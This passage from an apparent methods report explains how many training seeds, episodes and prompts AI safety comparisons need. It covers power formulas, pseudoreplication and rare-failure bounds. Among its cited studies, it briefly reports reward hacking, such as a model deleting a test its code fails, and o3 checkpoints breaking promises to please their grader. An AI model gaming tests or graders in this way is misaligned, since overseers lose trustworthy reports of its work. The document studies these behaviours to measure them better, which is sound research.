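
The seven models are better evidence for the method than the five repeats, because each model had its own fine-tuning run. Five of the models became more helpful, but the two Mistral models did not. Manoranjan and colleagues suggest that the Mistral family may be harder to steer, but with only one run per model, an unlucky run could also explain the result.

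### Emergent misalignment and reward hacking

Seeds can also determine whether a failure appears at all. One example is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models for it by fine-tuning each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. Another model then scored three answers to each of 240 prompts from 0 to 10, with 10 the best aligned.

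Five of the models had a statistically significant gap between the secure and insecure versions under at least one seed:

| Model | Gap with first seed | Gap with second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

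A researcher would have reported emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models using only the first seed, and in five using only the second. The results differ less between seeds than these counts suggest, because all five gaps are positive under both seeds and a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping the fine-tuning before misalignment appears, but how well this worked also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe point with the first seed was step 24 of 40, when the model had learned 96.6% of the task. With the second seed it was step 12, when the model had learned 75.1%. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first run would have produced a misaligned model in the second.

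The seed may matter similarly for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by deleting a test that its code fails. The model has to find a cheat by chance before training can reinforce it. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model by reinforcement learning and used a monitor of its internal states to penalise cheating. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

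Such a comparison needs several runs per arm if some runs learn to hack and others do not. Suppose 70% of runs learn to hack without a penalty and 20% do so with one. With one run per arm, a researcher would see hacking without the penalty and none with it only 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). Ten runs per arm could still leave doubt. If exactly seven and two of them hacked, Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, would give p = 0.07. An average over runs would also be misleading here, as it was for the pendulum task in the previous section.

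### What one training run can support

Some training runs are too expensive for outside researchers to repeat, and even a developer may have only one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, to find out whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader (the program that scores its answers) would reward, even when users or developers wanted something else.

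The researchers took four checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of a training run. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, one for every combination of conditions in their main experiment. The fine-tuning used invented documents to teach each copy that two parties, such as the grader and the developer, wanted opposite things. In a further experiment on honesty, a copy of a late checkpoint broke a promise in 87% of trials when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

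The main experiment has 144 fine-tuned copies, but all come from one reinforcement learning run. Højmark and colleagues calculated their intervals from the sampled answers, about 300 per copy in each test. The intervals therefore omit variation between fine-tuning seeds and between reinforcement learning runs.

The fine-tuning seed is unlikely to explain the result on promises. The grader's supposed preference changed the late checkpoint's behaviour by 78 points and the early one's by 16, a difference of 62 points. These numbers come from four fine-tuned copies. Luck would produce a difference that large at least 5% of the time only if the copies' rates had a standard deviation of about 16 points or more between seeds. In the extreme Llama case above, the standard deviation was probably about 4 points.

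One run can show that reinforcement learning is able to make a model more responsive to its grader, just as one failure can refute a claim that a safety method always works. But one run can't show how often responsiveness increases or how large the average increase is. If such runs vary a lot, a second one might have shown little change. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for an increase during training comes from one run, though they expect it to be typical.

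They also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to hack their rewards. On short programming tasks, the grader's preference changed the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by an average of 33 points and the reward-hacking version's by 86. For the second model, Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15. It helps that the effect was larger in both reward-hacking versions, but the sizes are very different, and each comparison again depends on one run.

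Claims that one method is better than another need more than one run per arm. With one run per arm in the running example, the measured difference has a standard deviation of √(25 + 25) = 7.1 points, and method A would look safer than method B about 29% of the time. The researcher could not tell this from the data, because a single run per arm gives no estimate of the between-run variance.

A study with one run per condition can still find patterns that recur across many conditions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. Its finding that deception tended to increase across models is more reliable than a ranking of any two models. It also reports no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility to emergent misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 across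 13 models. The two studies used different models and data, which may explain the disagreement. Seed noise may also have contributed, because random error in each model's score tends to hide a real correlation.

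## How many training seeds a comparison needs

How many runs a comparison needs depends on how much results vary between runs and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. In the running example, where method A violates in 12% of episodes and method B in 8%, the comparison needs about 25 runs per arm. Few studies have that many. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, examined 18 conference papers from 2022 that used a popular set of robot tasks and found that only three had more than ten runs.

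### The formula for two arms

Suppose each arm has n independent runs, and a run's measured violation rate has variance σ². The true difference between the methods is δ.

1. The average of one arm has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n and a standard error of √(2σ²/n).
2. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.
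3. The observed difference varies around δ. It passes the threshold 80% of the time if δ is 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre.
4. Power of 80% therefore requires δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ²/n). Solving for n gives n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

In the running example, σ² is 25 and δ is 4, so n = 2 × 7.84 × 25 / 16 = 24.5, or 25 runs per arm. The formula treats σ as known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs, which raises the number to 26. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the formula gives 33.

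Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to language models whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds, the same as in the running example. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. According to Verma, many published gains are about 2 points and come from one to three seeds.

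The standard deviation in the formula has to come from separately trained runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of a finite test instead. In the running example, a researcher who used only the within-run standard deviation of 3 points would plan for nine runs per arm instead of 25.

The table applies a t-test to the running example. The last column gives the smallest gap between the two averages that would be statistically significant if the measured spread equaled the true spread.

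| Runs per arm | Power to detect 4 points | Minimum detectable effect | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 15 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 20% | 10 points | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 40% | 6.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 69% | 4.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 26 | 81% | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |

Even with ten runs per arm, the comparison would miss the difference more than half the time. With three runs per arm, the minimum detectable effect is larger than method A's violation rate.

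Three runs per arm can be enough when the difference is many times larger than the spread. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared small language models using three seeds per arm, and the arms' averages differed by 7 to 12 standard deviations on four measures. The p-values (each the probability of a difference at least that large if the arms were equal) were between 0.003 and 0.008. In the running example, the difference would have to be at least 35 points to be equally clear.

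### Choosing an outcome that varies less

Researchers can also reduce the number of runs by choosing a less noisy outcome measure. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents with and without memory on a small grid-world task, using 30 seeds for each, and tested every run several times to separate evaluation noise from other variation. About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. Some papers report only whether each run "acquired" the task, meaning that its learning curve crossed a threshold. Detecting the same gap with this yes-or-no measure would take about a hundred seeds, because 76% of its variation was evaluation noise.

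A similar loss would occur in the running example if researchers recorded only whether each run's measured violation rate was below 10%. About 34% of A's runs and 66% of B's would pass. Detecting that difference would take about 37 runs per arm instead of 25, because a run with a 9% rate would count the same as one with a 1% rate.

A change in the training set-up can also reduce the spread. Verma found that models trained with their weights compressed to four bits had a standard deviation about a third as large as that of models with 16-bit weights, which reduced the number of seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. However, the ratio of two standard deviations is hard to measure. With five runs in each group, two set-ups with the same true spread would appear to differ at least threefold about 6% of the time. Results from comparing methods on compressed models also apply only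 to models trained in that form.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

With five runs per arm, the observed gap usually has to be at least 7.3 points to be significant. The true gap is 4 points, so a study that measured it correctly would be inconclusive. In the 20% of studies that do find a significant difference, the observed gap would average about 8 points, twice the true gap.

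In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) measured this exaggeration by simulating clinical trials with a true effect size of 0.5 and keeping only the significant results. At 80% power, the estimates averaged 1.13 times the true difference, and about 65% of those with the right sign were within 25% of the true difference. At 20% power, the estimates averaged 2.12 times the true difference, and fewer than 1% were that close. At 10% power, the average was 2.86 times.

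A significant result can also have the wrong sign, making the more dangerous method look safer. This happened in 0.5% of the significant results at 20% power and in 5.5% at 10% power. Such errors are more common when researchers skip the test and pick the arm with the lower average. In the running example, they would choose the wrong method about 10% of the time with five runs per arm and 16% with three.

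Small samples can also produce significant results when their few runs happen to agree closely. Jaksic and colleagues point out that this makes the measured spread too small. A modest gap can then pass the test. In the running example, a significant gap can therefore be smaller than 7.3 points, although significant gaps still average about 8.

The exaggeration comes from selecting results for significance. If every research group published its estimate, the average over many small studies would be close to 4 points. But journals and researchers favour significant results, so readers mostly see the large estimates.

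If a published effect is exaggerated, a new study planned around it will have too few runs. A group that read of an 8-point gap would calculate that it needs about eight runs per arm. Its power to detect the true gap of 4 points would be only about 32%, and it might wrongly conclude that the original finding was false. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* recommends calculating power, exaggeration and sign errors from an effect size that is plausible on theoretical grounds, either before a study or when evaluating a finished one.

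### Pilot runs measure the spread badly

Researchers rarely know σ in advance, so they estimate it from a small pilot experiment. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's weights. Five pilot runs of each version on HalfCheetah gave average rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs of each version would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and that ten runs would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran each version ten times, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

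Their calculation uses a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs per arm. They also used the difference seen in the pilot as the effect to detect, which is risky because five runs give only a rough estimate. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision.

The pilot's standard deviation is unreliable too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration of their Greek model three times and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. They estimated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm, assuming a standard deviation of exactly 4.4. Across the confidence interval, the number needed ranges from three seeds per arm to about 400.

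Even that interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Two of the three scores are almost equal and the third is nearly 8 points lower, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that some runs may fail, though three runs are too few to show how often this happens.

Even a somewhat larger pilot leaves the required number of runs uncertain. If a pilot of the running example has five runs per arm and measures a standard deviation of exactly 5 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 3.4 to 9.6 points. The full comparison could then need anywhere from 12 to 90 runs per arm.

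Underestimating the standard deviation is the more harmful error, because it leads to a study that is too small. Colas and colleagues show that a five-run pilot can easily underestimate it by 40%. For an effect size of 0.9, the calculation would then give seven runs per arm when 17 are needed. They recommend always training more runs than the calculation gives.

One way to decide how many more runs to plan is to use a cautious estimate of the standard deviation. For a pilot with five runs per arm, multiplying the measured standard deviation by 1.32 gives a value that the true one exceeds only about 20% of the time. In the running example, this raises the planned number from 25 runs per arm to 43.

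Pooling data from earlier experiments can make the estimate more precise. Ten configurations with three runs each measure a shared standard deviation about as well as 21 runs of one configuration. If the measured standard deviation is 5 points, the interval narrows to between 3.8 and 7.2 points. Pooling works only if the configurations have a similar spread, which is doubtful for very different algorithms. Henderson and colleagues found a much larger spread for DDPG than for TRPO on the same robot.

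Researchers can also recalculate the spread partway through the main experiment, ignoring which arm is ahead, and adjust the number of runs. This barely changes the false-positive rate, because the decision to continue does not depend on the difference between the arms.

### Which test to use with few runs

The choice of test matters most when there are few runs. Colas and colleagues trained two groups of five DDPG agents with identical code and settings, and both tests they tried found a significant difference between the groups. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564 points of reward. Each test gave a false positive in this one comparison, which is not enough to show that either is faulty.

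In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) drew thousands of small samples from known distributions, some bell-shaped, some with a long tail on one side and some with two peaks. They also used 192 real runs each of the algorithms SAC and TD3. They counted false positives by giving the two distributions the same centre, and measured power by moving the centres apart.

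The table shows how often four of the tests found a significant difference between samples from two normal distributions whose means were one standard deviation apart. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the results. The permutation test compares the observed difference with the differences produced by randomly reassigning the runs to the arms.

| Test | 3 runs per arm | 5 runs per arm | 10 runs per arm |
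|---|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | 12% | 27% | 55% |
| Mann-Whitney | 0% | 21% | 51% |
| Permutation | 25% | 30% | 56% |
| Bootstrap | 41% | 46% | 65% |

With only a handful of runs, the bootstrap has the highest apparent power but also gives too many false positives, because so few runs represent the full distribution poorly. Colas and colleagues advise against it with fewer than 50 runs per arm. With three runs per arm, a two-sided Mann-Whitney test can never be significant at the 5% level, because its p-value is 0.10 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

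The Mann-Whitney test produced many false positives when one distribution was symmetric and the other had a long tail, and adding runs made the problem worse. Safety comparisons can produce such data, because one method may fail rarely but badly while the other varies evenly around its average. The usual advice to switch to a rank test when data are not normally distributed can therefore be wrong.

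Colas and colleagues also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per arm, but their advice probably reflects a problem with their implementation. There are only three ways to split four runs into two pairs, so an exact permutation test with two runs per arm cannot give a p-value below 1/3. Their test nevertheless gave significant results in 30% of comparisons with two runs per arm when the effect size was 0.5. Mathieu and colleagues use permutation tests because an exact version keeps the false-positive rate at or below its stated level with any number of runs, provided that the two distributions are identical when the methods are equal.

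Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which was the most reliable overall. Its false-positive rate still rose to about 10% in some comparisons involving a long-tailed distribution, so they suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1%, when the distribution's shape is uncertain. In the running example, a 1% level raises the number of runs per arm from 25 to about 37.

### Adding seeds until the result is significant

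A researcher who finds a promising but inconclusive difference may train a few more runs and test again. If the researcher stops as soon as the result is significant, each additional test raises the overall chance of a false positive. Suppose two equal methods start with five runs per arm, and the researcher adds five per arm at a time, up to 25, testing at the 5% level after each batch. The chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. With ten batches it is about 19%, and with no limit on the number of batches it approaches 100%.

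A sequential test avoids this by dividing the permitted false positives among the tests in advance. AdaStop, the test that Mathieu and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning, works as follows for two methods, with batches of five runs per arm and at most five batches:

1. Before training, the researchers fix the batch size, the maximum number of batches and the total false-positive rate. With a total of 5%, each of the five tests may use about 1%.
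2. They train five runs of each method and calculate the difference between the two groups' total scores.
3. They calculate the same difference for each of the 126 ways to split the ten scores into two groups of five. If the methods are equal, each split is equally likely to be the real one.
4. They stop and report a difference if the real split is among the most extreme 1%. With 126 splits, only the single most extreme one qualifies, so every run of one method must beat every run of the other.
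5. Otherwise, they train five more runs of each method and repeat the test on all the scores so far. They reshuffle scores only within each batch and count only the reshufflings that would not have ended the test earlier.
6. If the fifth test is also inconclusive, they stop and report that they found no difference.

Mathieu and colleagues tested the procedure on the SAC and TD3 runs that Colas and colleagues had published. With batches of four runs and at most five batches, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used about 12 runs per arm on average. A test with a fixed sample size needed 15 runs per arm for 80% power. Researchers must still be able to train 20 runs per arm in case the early tests are inconclusive. When the two methods perform equally well, the procedure usually uses all 20.

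AdaStop's strict guarantee applies to testing whether two methods have identical score distributions, but researchers usually want to compare averages, which can be equal even when the distributions differ. In one simulation, two methods had the same average, but one of them scored at one level in about 90% of runs and much higher in the rest, while the other had no such rare successes. AdaStop reported a difference in up to 20% of these comparisons. A safety method with rare failed runs could cause the same problem. Mathieu and colleagues recommend allowing for at least 30 runs per arm in total, although the test may stop sooner.

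### Comparing more than two methods

Testing more pairs of methods also makes a false positive more likely. Comparing every pair of the seven safe algorithms in CRAX takes 21 tests. If the algorithms were all equal and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 66%. The tests share data, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

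The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. For 21 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/21 = 0.0024. In the running example, the formula gives about 47 runs per arm instead of 25. Researchers who only want to know whether a new method beats each of six older ones need six tests and about 38 runs per arm.

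Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.017 for all three, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. AdaStop uses a similar stepwise procedure that also accounts for the overlap between tests, which makes it less conservative than Bonferroni's correction.

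These corrections work only if researchers count every test they planned or tried. Reveron-Fonseca chose three main comparisons before training the agents for the second part of the study. One was never run, but it still counted towards Holm's correction, so the other two faced stricter significance thresholds. Reveron-Fonseca added an extra arm after 46 of the 80 planned runs had finished, labelled it exploratory and gave no verdict on it.

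Correcting for multiple tests within separate groups protects less against false positives than correcting all the tests together. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, applies Holm's correction separately within seven groups that contain 290 tests in total. If the tests' assumptions hold, each group has at most a 5% chance of containing a false positive. If the groups were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in the study could be as high as 30%.

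## How many episodes or prompts each run needs

Each extra evaluation episode makes a run's measured violation rate more precise, but it does not reduce the variation between runs. In the running example, a few hundred episodes per run are enough, and going beyond 1,000 reduces the number of training runs needed by at most one per arm. Rare failures require many more prompts. If one model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a researcher needs thousands of prompts per model to tell them apart reliably.

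### Why episodes cannot replace training runs

The variance of a run's measured rate is the between-run variance τ² plus the within-run variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the average violation rate and m is the number of episodes per run. More episodes shrink only the second part. In the running example, τ is 4 percentage points and p(1 − p) averages about 0.09 across the two methods, or 900 with rates in percentage points. The variance is therefore 16 + 900/m, and the two-arm power formula turns it into a number of runs for 80% power:

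| Episodes per run | Variance of a measured rate | Runs per arm | Episodes per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 + 90 = 106 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 16 + 0.9 = 16.9 | 17 | 17,000 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 16 | Unlimited |

Increasing the number of episodes per run from 10 to 100 reduces the number of runs needed per arm by 79, and increasing it from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by another eight. Tetteh and Fleming tested each driving agent on 50 drives. With that many episodes, this example would need 34 runs per arm. With the 128 trials that Tomilin and colleagues used, it would need 23.

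With only five runs per arm, testing each run on more episodes helps little. Even an unlimited number would lower the minimum detectable effect only from about 10 points to about 8.

How much extra episodes help depends on the outcome. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) reports both kinds of variance in reward for five robot control tasks, with ten runs of one algorithm and ten episodes per run. Testing each run on 100 episodes instead of ten would help most on a task of reaching for a target, where it would divide the standard deviation by 1.2, and would make almost no difference on a walking task. In the running example, the same change cuts the standard deviation from 10.3 points to 5, because a single yes-or-no outcome carries little information about a run's violation rate.

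Reveron-Fonseca also found that repeated testing helped more for one outcome than for another in the same runs. Testing each run three times instead of once cut the number of paired seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap in final success from 43 to only 36, because most of the variation in final success came from training. For the noisier yes-or-no verdict on whether a run had acquired the task, the number needed to detect a 10-point gap fell from 93 to 46. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new sampling seeds, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory.

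To see which case applies, a researcher can estimate the between-run variance by subtracting the within-run variance from the observed variance of the runs' rates. If the rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 10%, with 100 episodes per run, the observed variance is 25 and the within-run variance is about 9, which leaves a between-run variance of about 16. With few runs, this estimate is rough and can be negative. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, but it does not show that the runs are identical.

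### The cheapest split between runs and episodes

When testing is not free, the best number of episodes depends on how its cost compares with the cost of training:

1. Let T be the cost of training one run and c the cost of one evaluation episode. An arm of n runs then costs n(T + cm).
2. The required number of runs is proportional to τ² + w²/m, where w² stands for p(1 − p).
3. The total cost is therefore proportional to (τ² + w²/m)(T + cm), which equals τ²T + w²c + τ²cm + w²T/m.
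4. Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting τ²cm = w²T/m gives m = (w/τ) × √(T/c).

In the running example, w is 30 points and τ is 4. If training a run costs as much as 1,000 episodes, the best number of episodes per run is 7.5 × √1,000, or about 237. The comparison then needs 20 runs per arm, and each arm costs as much as 24,740 episodes. An arm would cost 11% more with 100 episodes per run, 37% more with 1,000, and over four times as much with ten.

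The number of episodes or prompts per run need not be exactly optimal. Halving or doubling the best number raises the required budget by only about 8%, so a rough estimate of the between-run variance is enough to choose it. This helps because small pilots give only imprecise estimates of that variance.

Because of the square root, the number of episodes also grows slowly as training takes more compute. The safety training in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* takes about 235 GPU-hours. If generating and judging one answer took one GPU-second, the formula would give about 6,900 answers per run. Stopping at 1,000 answers would require only one more training run per arm, although another 235 GPU-hours per arm is still a substantial addition.

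### Treating episodes as independent runs

Pseudoreplication can produce many false positives. Suppose two equal methods both average a 10% violation rate, with the same between-run spread as in the running example. An analyst who has five runs of 100 episodes per arm and treats them as 500 independent trials will report a significant difference about 24% of the time instead of 5%. Longer tests make the problem worse:

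| Episodes per run | Standard error the analyst assumes | True standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 points | 3.2 points | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 points | 2.6 points | 65% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 2.5 points | 88% |

If we treat episodes as independent, the estimated error keeps shrinking as we add episodes, but the true error stays near the limit set by having only five runs per method. Two sets of five runs almost never have exactly the same average, even if the methods are equally effective. With enough episodes, a test will detect that difference between the ten models, and we will mistake it for a difference between the methods.

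Biologists have studied this mistake for decades. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example in which researchers test ten rats on three days each and analyse the 30 measurements as if they came from 30 rats. They get p = 0.045, but the same t-statistic with the correct sample size gives p = 0.069. Lazic found the error in 12% of papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which did not give enough detail to be sure. According to *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020), more than half of published experiments in some fields have the problem.

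Whether repeated measurements count as independent depends on the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* disputes an argument that four measurements of one mouse, two under each treatment, are four independent data points. Treating them as independent can produce too many false positives if the experiment is about more than that one mouse. The same applies to episodes from one trained model when the claim is about the training method.

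### Correcting for clusters

A cluster is a group of observations that resemble each other because they share a source, such as all the episodes of one run. Medical researchers also have to account for clusters when they assign whole clinics, instead of individual patients, to a treatment. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the same sample-size formula as above, with clinics in place of runs and patients in place of episodes.

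The simplest correction is to calculate one violation rate per run and compare the two arms' rates with a t-test. Five runs per arm then give five data points per arm, however many episodes each run contains. Rutterford and colleagues note that this test works fairly well with few clusters (here, runs) and with data that are not normally distributed, and that it performs as well as an analysis of individual observations when the outcome is continuous and all clusters are the same size. If some runs have many more episodes than others, the analysis should give those runs more weight.

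Regression models can also account for clusters and let analysts include other variables. But they need enough clusters to work well, and five per arm is very few.

Another approach calculates how many independent trials the clustered data are worth. It uses the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. In the running example, the between-run variance is 16 and the variance of a single episode around its run's rate is about 900, so the intraclass correlation is 16/916, or 1.7%. The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

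design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 100 episodes per run, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.0175 = 2.7, so the 500 episodes in an arm give as much information as about 183 independent ones. Increasing the test to 1,000 episodes per run raises this only to about 271, and the limit for five runs is about 286, however many episodes each has. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.0175 has a large effect because it applies to every pair of episodes within a run.

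### Related prompts and repeated answers

Test prompts can also form clusters. Many safety tests combine a few attack templates with many harmful requests, and a model that resists a template once will probably resist it again. Miller calculated standard errors with and without a correction for clusters on three tests of ordinary skills. The corrected standard error was three times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages. It was only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test, so researchers have to estimate the effect of clustering from their own data.

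Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. They reduce sampling noise but give no information about other prompts. Miller works through a case in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance of the average by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number reduces it by more than two thirds. Using twice as many questions with one answer each takes the same number of answers as two per question, but halves the variance. New prompts are therefore a better use of the budget than repeated answers, unless good prompts are scarce or the goal is to study individual prompts.

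Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise because it changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. It can also make scores more variable across questions. At temperature zero, a model might always be right on a question it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it would otherwise answer correctly 40% of the time.

Too few test scenarios can limit a comparison regardless of the number of runs. Reveron-Fonseca tested every agent on the same 64 maps. Estimating the gap between agents with and without memory to within 5 points would take 21 paired seeds for those maps, but 178 for new maps. No number of seeds on those 64 maps would be enough to estimate the average success of agents without memory on new maps that precisely. Similarly, if all the runs in a comparison use the same prompts, the result may hold only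 for those prompts.

A report must also state what it counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 harmful prompts and five answers to each. Four prompts produced at least one answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can elicit harm. Users receive individual answers, however, and the share of those that are harmful is unknown because the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640.

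Independent trials are harder to count when the attackers are human. If an expert tries a hundred prompts in a row, adjusting each to the model's last reply, Kaur counts them all as one trial because the attempts depend on each other. An independent trial would need a new attacker, or at least for the same attacker to start over.

### When a test finds no failures

Tests of well-trained models often find no violations at all. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

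1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0.
2. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.
3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n.

The rule of three from the first section gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate after 1,000 clean episodes. Kaur applies the exact version to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. A clean result on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test in the study, lowers the bound to 0.14%.

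Researchers can also use the rule to choose the number of prompts before running a test. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. For a rate of 0.1%, meeting the same standard takes about 3,000 prompts. AdvBench has far fewer, so a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass it without a failure 59% of the time.

The rule of three requires independent trials, so it is misleading for episodes pooled across runs. Suppose five runs of a method each complete 100 episodes without a violation. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the violation rate, but if the method occasionally produces a badly failed run, the five runs may not include one. There are only five trials for estimating the share of runs that fail this way. The rule is a poor approximation for so few trials, and the exact upper bound on that share is 45%.

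### Comparing two rare failure rates

Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more prompts than bounding one model's harm rate. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test.

Existing test sets are much smaller. Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons for each of eight published test sets, using one-sided tests. Power was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. The highest power among the eight was 59.3%, below the 80% threshold. With 520 prompts, the more harmful model gives about 5.2 harmful answers on average and the safer one 2.6. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so chance alone often produces a gap as large as the real one.

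The same 520 prompts are more useful for bounding a single rate. A clean result on AdvBench would be strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%. It would be about 14 times as likely from a model with a rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3. Kaur therefore argues against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, since they are adequate for common harms, though nearly uninformative about very rare ones.

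At lower rates, the required number of prompts quickly becomes impractical. By the same formula, a two-sided test needs about 47,000 prompts per model to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

Kaur's calculations treat the prompts as independent, although real test sets contain families of similar prompts. With 25 prompts per family and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Clustering also makes a test with no failures more likely at any given harm rate, so such a result is weaker evidence that the rate is low. Kaur also assumes the harm rates and acknowledges that the exact power figures depend on them, but still expects benchmarks to work for rates near 1% and fail for rates near 0.01%.

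Comparing two training methods, rather than two finished models, also means allowing for variation between training runs. Suppose the methods have average rates of 1% and 0.5%, and the true rates of individual runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The comparison would then need 16 runs per method even with unlimited prompts, and 25 with 520 prompts per run.

### Error bars for short tests

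Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. The usual 95% interval for a rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of episodes or prompts. If a run has no violations, the interval has zero width, as though the model were certain to be safe, and if it has very few, the interval can extend below zero.

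The *Wilson interval* avoids both problems. Instead of using the measured rate to calculate the error, it includes every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. For a test of 100 episodes, the two methods give:

| Violations in 100 episodes | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 8 | 2.7% to 13.3% | 4.1% to 15.0% |

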